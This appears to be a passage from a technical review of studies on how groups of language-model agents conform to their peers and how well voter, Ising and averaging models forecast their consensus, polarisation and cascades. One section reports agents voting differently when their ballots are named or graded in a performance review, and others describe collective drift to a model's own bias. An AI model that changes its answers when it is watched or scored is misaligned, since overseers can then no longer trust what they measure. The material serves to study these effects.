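In a voter model, only the share of disagreeing contacts matters, not their number. But for most of the models that De Marzo and colleagues tested, β fell as the list of peers grew longer, while the threshold ln(N)/2 rises with group size N. The critical group size is the N at which β equals the threshold. They estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

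The simulations support these estimates for these models. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o took steeply longer to agree near their critical sizes, while GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree grew slowly as group size increased, as the tanh rule predicts for β = 3.75. The evidence for large groups is thin. Most group sizes had five runs, but GPT-4 Turbo had only three with 500 agents and one with 1,000. In another simulation, 150 Llama 3 70B agents had 10 sweeps to agree, then split by opinion, and each part started again. The splitting continued until the parts were small, and a part with 25 agents agreed quickly.

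All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, so it was reasonable to expect that the critical size of newer models would exceed any practical group size.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, sent the same prompt to six models and estimated β for lists of different lengths.

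| Model | β as the list grows | Critical group size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Too high to measure: follows the majority every time | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Too high to measure: follows the majority every time | None |
| DeepSeek-chat | Steady at about 1.9 | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Falls slowly | About 1,600 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Falls | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | Falls | About 900 |

If every agent always follows the majority, 1,000 agents reach consensus in about 7 sweeps, the time it takes for every member of the minority to have a turn. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, so they can count the list. They are also newer and more capable than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

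Itkin's limits aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the definitions of critical size differ. Itkin uses the group size at which β falls to 1, since no lasting majority can form when β is lower. De Marzo and colleagues use the size at which unanimity becomes unreachable, which is much smaller. By their rule, DeepSeek's β of 1.9 would be too low for unanimity in groups of more than about 45 agents, and about 27 agents in a group of 1,000 would dissent. Itkin's method also overestimates β for short lists, which helps to explain why GPT-4o has a β of about 7 in this test, while a critical size of 80 implies a β of about 2.2 at that size. Llama 3.3 is also a later model than Llama 3.

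Which rule is right depends on how agents respond to large majorities. Itkin reports that agents followed a 75–25 majority every time, at every list length, and that only narrow majorities became harder to follow as lists grew. For β = 1.9, the tanh formula predicts that they would do so only 87% of the time. If DeepSeek does follow such majorities every time, its curve levels off at a smaller majority than tanh does, agents near consensus almost never leave the majority, and a group could become unanimous despite its modest β. The forecast of 27 dissenters extrapolates from a curve fitted mainly at moderate majorities.

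A forecaster can test this for a given model by showing it lists of peers who all hold the same opinion and counting how often its answer disagrees. For 1,000 agents to become unanimous, fewer than about one answer in 1,000 may disagree with such a list. If the model agrees with all of about 3,000 lists, the forecaster can be 95% confident that its rate of disagreement is below that limit.

### Why long lists weaken the response

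De Marzo and colleagues tested whether the decline in β could be explained by models miscounting long lists. They gave ten models a sequence made up of two letters and asked which letter was more frequent. When a letter could make up any share of the sequence, all ten models answered correctly at least 94% of the time. When each letter made up between 40% and 60%, accuracy ranged from 72% to 95% and mostly changed little between sequences of 51 and 501 letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly follows majorities, did better than GPT-4 Turbo at 501 letters (80% against 75%). They concluded that the decline in β comes from the social wording of the prompt.

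When Itkin added the number of peers on each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling as the list of peers grew, and its critical size disappeared. DeepSeek's β was already steady and didn't change. Itkin concludes that the limit lies in turning a list into a count. The added sentence also made the prompt slightly longer, but GPT-4o's response also stayed steady as the list grew when Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common.

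The two sets of results are consistent if GPT-4o can count when asked to, but does not count reliably when asked to choose an opinion to support. If so, an engineer can control whether a large group agrees by showing the models a tally or leaving it out, at least with older models. A forecast based on lists would fail for a platform that displays totals, such as the number of likes on each side.

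Short lists show the opposite trend. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after several others had unanimously given a wrong answer. They asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times. Each model then chose between two of the words it had produced and two implausible ones, first alone and then after 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the less preferred of its own two words. One participant raised the share of answers for that word by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, with the increase levelling off at five.

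Neither the power rule nor the tanh formula with a fixed β allows for the effect of the number of peers, because both use only the share of peers who hold an opinion, which is the same for one peer as for ten unanimous peers. In the running example, the effect has levelled off by 8 contacts. Accounts with only one or two contacts would follow their peers less than a curve measured with long lists of peers implies.

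### Separating conformity from bias

Models often prefer one option before they know what anyone else thinks. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add this intrinsic bias to the formula as a second number, h:

P(m) = {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1} / 2

The bias h shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. If h = 0.3, the agent is equally likely to choose either option when m = −0.3, so 65% of its peers must favour the other option to cancel the bias. The formula fitted almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as energy and social policy. A bias can also determine which opinion a group ends up with, which is a separate question from how strongly its members conform.

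Swapping labels at random and pooling the answers averages a curve shifted to the left with one shifted to the right. This doesn't remove the bias, and the pooled curve is flatter than either. For a model with β = 3 and h = 0.3, the pooled curve rises near the even split as if β were about 1.5. The pooled curve is correct for the simulations in the 2025 preprint by De Marzo and colleagues, who swapped the labels on every turn, but not for a deployed population whose labels stay the same. Fitting each label order separately gives both β and h. With the words "yes" and "no", the bias towards "yes" was so strong that the pooled curve no longer rose steadily, and even unanimous peers did not bring it to 0 or 1.

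*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) swaps the labels throughout whole simulations. Agents sit on a square grid, and each receives the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours and replies with the state it would like to have. In half of the runs, "yes" and "no" are swapped in every prompt and recorded answer. The swap would reverse the recorded outcome if the words determined it, and would make no difference if the neighbours alone did. For Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini, the two halves ended as approximate mirror images with no overlap, so the words determined which state prevailed.

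De Nobili then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of "yes". The line's slope measures conformity, and its height when neighbours are evenly split measures bias. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the slope corresponds to β = 1.4, and the bias is as strong as a lead of 2, twice the largest possible lead. An agent whose four neighbours all hold "no" therefore still answers "yes" about 94% of the time. The slope for Phi-4-mini was close to zero, and Mistral 7B stayed near full agreement at every temperature because of its bias. In such groups, agreement among many agents gives little more information than one agent's answer.

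The result depends on the labels as well as the models. In the 2025 preprint, bias in the labels "yes" and "no" made pooling fail, and the models were small. In De Nobili's preliminary tests, changing the prompt greatly shifted the balance between conformity and bias.

Bias also explains why a model may appear not to conform at all. In the fill-in-the-blank experiment, ten participants shifted the model's answers by 30 percentage points towards words close in meaning to its favourite, by 24 points towards words with a partly similar meaning, and not at all towards words with a very different meaning. The same β can produce all three results. At β = 2, unanimous peers multiply the odds of an option by about 55, which raises an option from 20% to 93% but raises one that the model would choose once in 10,000 times only to about 0.5%. An experimenter therefore cannot infer β from a shift in percentage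 points without knowing how often the model chooses the option without peers.

### An agent that knows its previous answer

Many agents keep a record of their last answer, and including it in the prompt changes the response. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered "yes" or "no", gave the percentage of its 10 peers who had answered the opposite, and asked for a final answer. They repeated each combination 30 times for 45 questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI. The chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve as a function of that percentage, but the curve's midpoint depended on the kind of question and the previous answer.

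| Question about green energy | Peers who must disagree for "yes" to become "no" half the time | Peers who must disagree for "no" to become "yes" half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Values ("Do you value…?") | 85% | 63% |
| Beliefs ("Do you believe…?") | 69% | 68% |
| Attitudes ("Do you have a positive feeling about…?") | 63% | 93% |

Each row combines the model's lean towards one answer with the effect of its previous answer. For values, an agent that said "yes" switches half the time at m = −0.70 (with m positive for "yes"), and one that said "no" does so at m = 0.26. The midpoint is −0.22, so the model leans towards "yes" with h = 0.22. Half the distance between the two points is 0.48, so the previous answer counts as much as a lead of 0.48 among the agent's peers. For attitudes, the model leans towards "no" by 0.30 and the previous answer counts for 0.55. For beliefs, there is almost no lean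 and the previous answer counts for 0.37.

Whether the prompt includes the agent's own answer has a large effect on a forecast. If the prompt omits it, an agent facing an even split chooses either answer with about equal probability, and the group soon moves away from the split if β is above 1. If the prompt includes it and the agent switches only when about 70% of its peers disagree, the agent will almost always keep its answer, so a fully connected group can stay evenly split indefinitely. This deadlock looks like the coexistence that voter models predict for q below 1, except that agents in a coexisting population keep switching.

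The midpoint also varied with the model. GPT-4o-mini, tested only on the economic questions about green energy, switched half the time when 40–50% of peers disagreed. Gemini's midpoint for switching from "yes" to "no" was lowest for economic arguments (63% on average over the three topics) and highest for moral arguments (74%). Among topics, mandatory vaccination had the lowest midpoint, at 64%, and green energy the highest, at 74%. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a response measured on one topic applies to another.

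### Claims, sources and observers

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave agents a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston and told them that between 0 and 10 of their 10 peers had accepted it, while the others had not yet given an opinion. They read the probability of acceptance from the model's logits, the scores from which it computes how likely each next word is, instead of sampling answers. One query gives the exact probability, but the method needs access to those scores and measures an answer given without any preceding reasoning.

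With Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, a plausible claim needed 3 endorsements from expert peers or about 9.4 from unreliable ones to reach a 50% chance of adoption. An agent instructed to be credulous needed only one peer, while one instructed to be hardened or sceptical never adopted the claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that the curves of adoption probability against number of endorsements had nearly the same shape once their midpoints were lined up. Adding up separate effects of claim, source and persona explained 92% of the variation in the midpoint for Qwen and 80% for Mistral 7B. If this holds for larger models, a forecaster could measure the curve's steepness once, and then measure only how far the curve shifts for each new topic or type of agent.

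Their prompt differs from a vote, however, because peers who haven't given an opinion are not opponents. They needed a second curve for agents who already believed the claim, and those agents hardly ever gave it up. A curve measured on undecided agents therefore can't predict how often convinced ones change their minds.

Agents also respond to what the prompt says will happen to their answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room. Each agent had an assigned private preference and learned that all the peers it had asked preferred the other fruit. The researchers swapped the fruits and averaged the results to cancel any preference the models had for one fruit over the other.

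Four of the six models voted with their four peers more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Telling agents that the vote would count in their performance review raised conformity in five of the six. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a named ballot but reacted strongly to the performance review. Llama 3.1 8B conformed in none of the conditions. Conformity also rose in five models when the prompt said that the peers had seen the room, which suggests that agents respond to both their peers' information and the social situation.

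These figures come from tests with unanimous peers, so we can't tell from them whether observation steepens the whole curve or only makes agents less attached to their private preference. Three of the models also ran at temperature 0 and two at 0.1, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer. The 120 repeats of each prompt are therefore nearly identical and are little evidence of how the model would answer a slightly different prompt. Still, a β measured with anonymous test prompts may be too low for agents whose votes are public or whose operators grade them.

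### Wording and temperature

In the 2025 preprint, rewording the question changed the results less for stronger models. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions, including one that replaced "friends" with "people" and one that asked which group to join on a social network. GPT-4 Turbo gave similar curves for all five. One version changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's curve somewhat, and two gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that tanh did not fit.

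Temperature divides the log-odds of a one-word answer, so raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 should cut both β and the effect of bias to a fifth. But De Marzo and colleagues found no substantial change between these settings in three models, probably because most of the randomness in the answers came from the prompts, which varied in names, order and labels, and not from sampling. In the small models that De Nobili tested, both conformity and bias weakened as the temperature rose, and the strong bias of Phi-4-mini had almost vanished at 0.3.

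Repeating one fixed list at a low temperature may produce a very steep curve, because the model gives the same answer every time. Agents in a real population read lists that differ in names and order, and their answers vary more. The test lists should vary in the same way.

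## Checking forecasts against language-model populations on fixed networks

To forecast what a population will do from how one agent responds to its peers, we have to calculate the combined behaviour of many such agents. This calculation can fail even when the measurement of the single agent is accurate. The studies below compare such calculations with what populations of language-model agents did on networks whose links never change.

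### From single answers to a cascade

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, forecast how far four political posts would spread among 1,000 agents that all ran Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent's prompt gave the number of accounts it followed that supported the post and asked whether it would reshare it. Agents had no memory and were asked again each time another account they followed shared the post. Before the simulation, the researchers put the same question to single agents for 147 different totals of followed accounts, between 1 and 155. For each total, they asked it 200 times at every possible number of sharing accounts, which took about two million queries per post.

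An agent's chance of resharing a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. An agent with 10 contacts, 2 of whom had shared, reshared at most 1% of the time, while an agent with 100 contacts, 20 of whom had shared, reshared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Any rule based only on the fraction gives both agents the same chance, which is 4% for the power rule with q = 2.

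Turning the measured chances into a forecast takes two steps. The first accounts for repeated exposure. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of resharing when one contact has shared, 10% when two have and 20% when three have. The chance that it declines all three times is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, so there is about a 32% chance that it has reshared by the time three contacts have shared.

The second step works out how many contacts will end up sharing. Let u be the share of agents who share from the start, and r the chance that any given contact ends up sharing. In the running example, a contact has 7 other contacts besides the account itself, so

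r = u + (1 − u)·F(r)

Here F(r) is the chance that the contact reshares, averaged over how many of those 7 have shared. Repeating the calculation from r = 0 until r stops changing imitates the growth of the cascade. If accounts reshare as soon as two contacts have done so, 10 initial sharers become about 15, while 20 reach nearly all 1,000 accounts. The tipping point is about 13 initial sharers.

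Baumann and Starnini applied this calculation to random networks with an average of 2 or 5 contacts per agent and to a network with hubs and an average of about 6. They ran 100 cascades of the full language-model population for each combination of post, network and number of initial sharers. The forecasts matched the final cascade sizes and the tipping points. On the hub network, the tipping points ranged from 6% to 15% of agents, depending on the post.

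Forecasts from an averaged response did much worse. The researchers gave every agent the same response curve, a plain average of the curves measured for each number of contacts that occurs in the network. On the hub network, the forecast final size was off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post. The averaged curve also implied that a handful of initial sharers would set off a cascade. Most agents there have 3 to 5 contacts, but the plain average gives 94% of the weight to the 11% of agents with 10 or more, who reshare when a smaller share of their contacts have done so. Weighting the average by the number of agents with each number of contacts reduced this problem, but some error remained.

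The averaged forecast is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so no fixed correction would repair it. On the sparsest network, an agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared a post on gun rights, reshared it 82% of the time, whereas the averaged response gives 45%. The averaged forecast missed a cascade that reached most of the population. A response measured only on agents with 155 contacts, which resembles the fully connected set-up of De Marzo and colleagues, also failed. When it was applied by the fraction of contacts who had shared, the forecast was that every network would tip at once, and when it was applied by the number, the forecast was that posts would hardly spread.

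The work is much easier when every account has the same number of contacts. In the running example each account has 8, so the forecaster needs 8 sets of 200 answers, or 1,600 queries per post. The averaged response is exact because there is only one curve.

The success of the full measurement is largely to be expected. The agents saw only the post and the two numbers, so running the population amounts to drawing again from the measured chances. The small failures are therefore surprising. A post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than forecast, and on the two random networks its cascades came closer to the averaged forecast. If agents had memories, different personas or access to their contacts' arguments, each of these would need a separate measurement.

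Sharing is also irreversible in this experiment, so the results concern contagion rather than consensus. They support measuring a response at the right number of contacts but provide no evidence on how long two opinions coexist or which one takes over.

### Which word wins, and in how large a group

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that can reverse their choices. They play the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and gain 100 points if the words match or lose 50 if they differ. Agents remember their last five encounters and are not told to agree as a group. The researchers used 11 word pairs, such as "tall" and "short", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

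An agent can be in 1,365 different memory states, counting those from its first few encounters. For each state, the researchers recorded in a table the model's probability of choosing each word. They then used the table in place of the live model to simulate populations far too large to run otherwise. To check the table, they compared it with 1,000 live answers in each of 64 states for one model and word pair. Four states differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. In three further comparisons, live populations of various sizes chose each word about as often as the simulated populations did.

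For very large groups, the forecast needs no simulation. Let x_s be the share of agents in memory state s, and P_s(i, j) the chance that an agent in state i moves to state s after meeting an agent in state j. The share then changes as

dx_s/dt = −x_s + Σ x_i·x_j·P_s(i, j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states i and j. Full agreement on either word can be a resting point of these equations. If a small disturbance to it dies out, agreement lasts, and if the disturbance grows, the population moves away.

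The equations identified the exceptions. Large Llama populations never settled on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more", and the equations give no securely stable agreement for either pair. By the values that Flint and colleagues list, agreement on either word is stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. In those cases the forecaster cannot tell the winner from stability alone, and has to follow the equations from the agents' first choices to see which word they lead to.

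Chance can affect which word wins in small groups, where a few early matches can settle the outcome, but large groups settle on the same word every time. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. The size at which the winner becomes certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, so forecasts of the winner among 1,000 agents can be definite in some cases but only probabilistic in others.

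The complete table of responses predicts which option a population settles on, but one agent's first choice is a poor guide. With no memory, Llama favours "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", all four models start from nearly the same preference, yet populations of two of them settle on "her" and populations of the other two on "his".

All these populations were fully connected. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tests the same tables on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, which shows how far a forecast for a fully connected group carries over. In one network, every agent had exactly 4 contacts. In two others, every agent had at least 4, with averages of 4.8 and 8.6, and the network averaging 8.6 had pronounced hubs. A population counted as agreed when 98%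 of recent encounters produced matching words.

The forecast of speed carried over worst. For three of the four models, fewer contacts meant slower agreement. With 4 contacts each, QwQ populations of 10,000 agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as fully connected ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 contacts, they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the delay almost vanished. Llama did not follow this order for eight word pairs, and for three of them the order was reversed. The pair approximation for q = 2 with 8 contacts predicts a delay factor of about 1.7.

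In 42 combinations, every run reached agreement on every network, and in 40 of them the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When all agents were connected to each other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had 4 contacts, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" reversed in the same way. Chance does not explain the reversal, because it becomes more reliable as the population grows.

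Sparse networks also led to agreement in one case. Llama populations never settled on "old" or "young" when fully connected, but always did when each agent had 4 fixed contacts, typically after 64 to 79 rounds, with as many encounters per round as there are agents. They almost never settled on the network with hubs. Populations choosing between "less" and "more" stayed mixed in nearly every setting.

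To find the cause, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every encounter while keeping each agent's number of contacts. The agreement that had emerged only on fixed networks disappeared completely, so it depends on agents repeatedly meeting the same few partners. In the cases that agreed on both kinds of network, reshuffling mostly sped agreement up, by 45% in the ten slowest cases. Repeated meetings let neighbours settle on a word early, which can start an agreement that a mixed population never reaches but can also leave pockets that hold on to a different word. Mean-field theory leaves out these pockets and cannot forecast either effect.

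On the network with hubs, the best-connected agents reached a given rate of matching words first, but agents with 4 or 5 contacts typically needed only about 1.5 times as many rounds, even though the hubs had by then taken part in about eight times as many encounters. Passaro and colleagues also planted agents that never change their word, and for most models these overturned an established word more easily on networks than in fully connected groups.

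### Rules fitted to conversations

Agents in deployed systems exchange arguments as well as votes, and nobody can list every message an agent might receive. Researchers can instead fit a rule to some conversations and test it on others. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physics of Agents* with about 10,000 groups, nearly all of 32 agents, using four small models including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise. Links between agents were either friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt sorted incoming messages by link type. Over eight rounds, the agents discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement to accept or reject.

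The rule comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. An agent chooses the first option with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

where h adds up the opinions of its neighbours, each counted as +1 or −1 and multiplied by a weight, plus the agent's own leaning. The researchers estimated the leaning from the persona and the question. If all links are friendly, this is the tanh rule with an intrinsic bias, with one difference: the rule adds up the neighbours' opinions where tanh averages them. A majority of 60 in 100 therefore pulls ten times as hard as a majority of 6 in 10.

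El and colleagues scored the forecasts by averaging accuracy over agents who changed their opinion and agents who kept it, and over both opinions. Predicting that all agents will keep their current opinions scores 50% for the next round by this measure. The table gives the range across the four models and both question types, on networks not used for fitting.

| Forecasting rule | Accuracy for the next round | Accuracy over eight rounds, from first opinions only |
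|---|---|---|
| Opinions never change | 50% | 53–65% |
| Own leaning only | 45–60% | 45–60% |
| Own leaning and the group average | 54–73% | 56–68% |
| Ising-type rule with one weight | 50–76% | 48–67% |
| Ising-type rule with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly links | 75–86% | 61–77% |

The last rule clearly predicts the next round best. Its advantage shrinks over eight rounds because errors in one round carry over into the next. In three of the eight combinations of model and question type, it beat the group-average rule by one percentage point or less. Knowing who talks to whom therefore helps much more reliably in predicting an agent's next move than in predicting its final opinion.

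The rule also transferred to other networks. With weights fitted to GPT-4o-mini on random networks, it remained the best rule in 15 of 16 comparisons, which included square and triangular grids. Its accuracy on the new types of network was 85–98% for the next round and 60–89% over eight rounds. In another test with 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy was about 80% for the next round and 70% over eight rounds. This test used the models closest to current ones in the set, but the researchers refitted the weights for it.

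El and colleagues sort group states into three regimes. In indifference, agents hold weak opinions, so the same agent gives different answers when asked five times. In polarisation, agents hold firm opinions and split about evenly, regardless of who is linked to whom. In consensus, most agents firmly hold the same opinion. Groups usually began in indifference and moved towards the other two regimes. Because the researchers set the boundaries to put about a third of all observations in each regime, the shift over time is informative but each regime's overall share is not.

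The fitted weights explain the shift, because they imply that a small lead grows for every combination of model and question type, as it does in a fully connected group when β is above 1. They also show why consensus is common. Friendly neighbours had weights of 0.99 to 3.03. Unfriendly neighbours had weights of at most 0.73, and the weight was clearly negative in only one case, so agents rarely did the opposite of what an unfriendly neighbour said.

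The rule forecast the mix of outcomes across many groups better than the outcome for a single group. The researchers classified groups by whether they started with a majority and whether it lasted, weakened or switched sides. The rule reproduced the share of each type with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, and 10 at worst. But when the researchers ran the same agents on the same question and network four times, the runs often ended up as different types, and no rule can reliably predict how a single run of such a group will end.

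A forecast can even leave out the network if it only needs to predict how much a group will agree. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents judged medical claims as correct, incorrect or neither over ten rounds. Half the simulations used the same Llama model for every agent, and the other half used a mixture of this model and versions trained further in fields such as medicine or chemistry. The researchers fitted four rules to the agents' changes of belief and used them to simulate the populations again.

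A rule that used an agent's current belief and the share of the population holding each belief reproduced the level of agreement best, with a fidelity of 92–99%. Using the shares among the agent's neighbours instead lowered fidelity by about 1 to 3 points, even though agents could see only their neighbours. In groups of 48 on random or small-world networks, most neighbourhoods probably resembled the whole population. In mixed populations, however, predictions of a particular agent's belief in the next round were best when the rule also used the agent's model and assigned role.

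The populations that ran a single model were easy to forecast because most of them began in almost complete agreement. The mixed populations are a better test because they began with about 70% of agents holding the most common belief, a share that rose on average during the discussion. In these populations, a rule that used only the agent's current belief had a fidelity of 73–76%, compared with 92–93% when the rule used the share of the population holding each belief.

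Neither of these studies arranged agents into camps with different opinions, where network structure should matter most. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) varied how strongly agents linked to others with the same starting opinion. Pairs of agents debated whether a ship remains the same after every part has been replaced, and moved one step towards or away from each other on a seven-point scale. Networks with many links between the camps favoured convergence, while segregated networks could preserve separate opinions. This agrees with the voter-model calculation for two groups when q is above 1, but only in direction. The study made no numerical forecast, and the strength of the effect differed between the two language models it used.

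### Averaging models get the speed right and the opinion wrong

DeGroot's averaging model separately forecasts how fast disagreement shrinks and where opinions end up, so an experiment can confirm one forecast and refute the other. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested both with 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that exchanged written statements for 80 rounds on topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. The prompts told some agents to give their own previous opinion 80% of the weight and others to give it 60%, with the rest divided equally among their contacts. Another language model rated each statement from "against" to "for", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

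In the averaging model, disagreement falls by the same proportion every round. The proportion depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, λ₂, which is close to 1 when the network has bottlenecks or agents mostly listen to themselves. The time for disagreement to halve is

t = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

If each account has 8 random contacts, as in the running example, and gives itself a weight of 60%, λ₂ is about 0.86 and disagreement halves about every 5 rounds. At a weight of 80%, λ₂ is about 0.93 and halving takes 10 rounds. These values barely depend on the number of accounts, whereas the consensus time of the linear voter model grows in proportion to it.

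The observed halving times closely followed this formula over 110 experiments with different networks and weights, but the forecast of the final opinion failed. In the averaging model, the group ends at a weighted average of its starting opinions, with more weight for central agents. The root-mean-square error of this forecast was 0.32, about a third of the whole scale. When the researchers reduced the final opinion to "for", "neutral" or "against", the forecast was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The groups drifted to the language model's usual position on each topic, largely regardless of where they began.

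The success in predicting speed also depends on knowing the weights in advance, which forecasters seldom do. Here, the prompts stated them. When the researchers removed the numbers and described agents only as self-confident or open-minded, the final disagreement nearly doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165.

The obvious remedy is to fit the weights to conversations. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) compared eight averaging models on discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, using versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Each averaging model was fitted to some runs and tested on others. Adding a constant pull towards one opinion, the same for all agents, reduced the error in the forecast average opinion by 81–88% for Llama and 56–66% for Qwen. For Gemma on climate change, the pull made the forecast slightly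 worse, because the model without it was already accurate.

The fitted weights show how little the starting opinions count. For Llama on vaccines, the pull has a weight of 0.26 towards an opinion of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, while each agent's starting opinion has a weight of 0.035. The average opinion should then settle near

(0.035 × start + 0.26 × 0.60) / (0.035 + 0.26)

Two populations that start with opposite opinions, at −0.5 and 0.5, end close together, at about 0.47 and 0.59 respectively.

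The other additions to the averaging model, letting agents hold on to their starting opinions or listen more to those who already agree with them, changed the errors by a few percent at most. The pull also barely improved the forecast of how widely opinions would vary around the average. A model without any influence from neighbours had the lowest error for several combinations of language model and topic. The prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance, so neighbours' influence may differ in other set-ups.

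These small neighbour weights are hard to reconcile with the result of Yazici and colleagues, in which the network determined how fast opinions changed. The most likely reason is that Yazici and colleagues' prompts told agents how much weight to give to others. Without such instructions, the model's own leaning may determine how fast opinions change as well as where they end up.

Probine and colleagues also gave every link its own weight, which fit the training runs better but predicted new runs little or no better. A forecaster can therefore use a few shared weights. The test used one network for each of two combinations of model and topic, so it is weaker evidence that the same weights work on other networks.

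### Which forecasts held up

The table gives forecasts of the end state, the time to reach it and the winning opinion for each study that tested a numerical rule.

| Study | End state | Time | Winning opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and Starnini | Held when measured for each number of contacts | Not tested | Does not apply: one post, no rival |
| Flint and colleagues | Held, including the populations that never agreed | Not tested against a forecast | Held in large groups; a matter of probability in small ones |
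| Passaro and colleagues, applying the fully connected result to networks | Held in 43 of 44 combinations | Failed: up to 12 times too short | Held in 40 of 42 combinations |
| El and colleagues | Held for the mix of outcomes, not for single groups | Not scored separately | Only partly, agent by agent |
| Savcisens and colleagues | Held for the level of agreement | Held over ten rounds | Not scored for the group |
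| Yazici and colleagues | Held: groups mostly agreed | Held when prompts fixed the weights | Failed: no better than guessing |
| Probine and colleagues | Average held with a constant pull; spread did not improve | Not scored separately | Held in most cases with a constant pull |

The winning opinion could be forecast only when the researchers had measured or fitted the model's own leaning on the topic. Starting shares, which decide the odds in the linear voter model, predicted the winner poorly. Time is the least tested of the three, and the fully connected calculation is unreliable for predicting it when agents have only a few contacts.

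None of these studies fitted a value of q. They support measuring a response and calculating its consequences, but the power rule itself has not been tested on these populations. Before using the rule, a forecaster should check whether an agent with 2 disagreeing contacts out of 10 switches as often as one with 20 out of 100.

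## Checking forecasts when contacts are chosen by agents or a feed

In voter models where agents can change their contacts, the forecast is consensus, coexistence or fragmentation, depending on q and on how often agents replace contacts. Several research groups have let language-model agents choose their contacts, or let software choose what the agents read. Some of their populations agreed and others divided. None of these groups set out to test the voter forecasts, so comparing their results with the forecasts requires translating their rules into the model's terms.

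### Agents that choose their own partners

The closest match is *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which simulated populations of 1,000 agents, mostly on GPT-3.5. Each population discussed party allegiance, gun control or a ban on abortion. Agents placed themselves on a five-point scale from left to right, and 40% of them started out neutral. In each round, an agent decided whether to keep talking to its current partner, and if it declined, the software assigned it a random new one. The agent then wrote a message to persuade that partner, and agents updated their opinions based on the messages they had received. No prompt told agents to prefer partners who agreed with them.

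The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% for party allegiance, 5.1% for abortion and 0.4% for gun control. By the end, 48.5% to 88.3% of interactions were between agents in the same camp, and 7% to 10% were between agents in opposing camps. The left-leaning camp was larger at first because right-leaning agents sometimes moved left even after talking to someone who shared their view. When agents had to check their own messages and opinions for consistency, the camps were about equal in size.

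Piao and colleagues then replaced the network the agents had built with a random or static one, and one camp came to dominate. This matches the direction the voter model forecasts for q above 1, where a population with fixed random contacts reaches agreement and one that often replaces contacts splits. The camps still talked to each other, so the outcome was polarisation, not fragmentation. But the language model's leftward lean could also make one camp dominate. Repeated runs would help separate the explanations, because without a lean each side should win about half of them.

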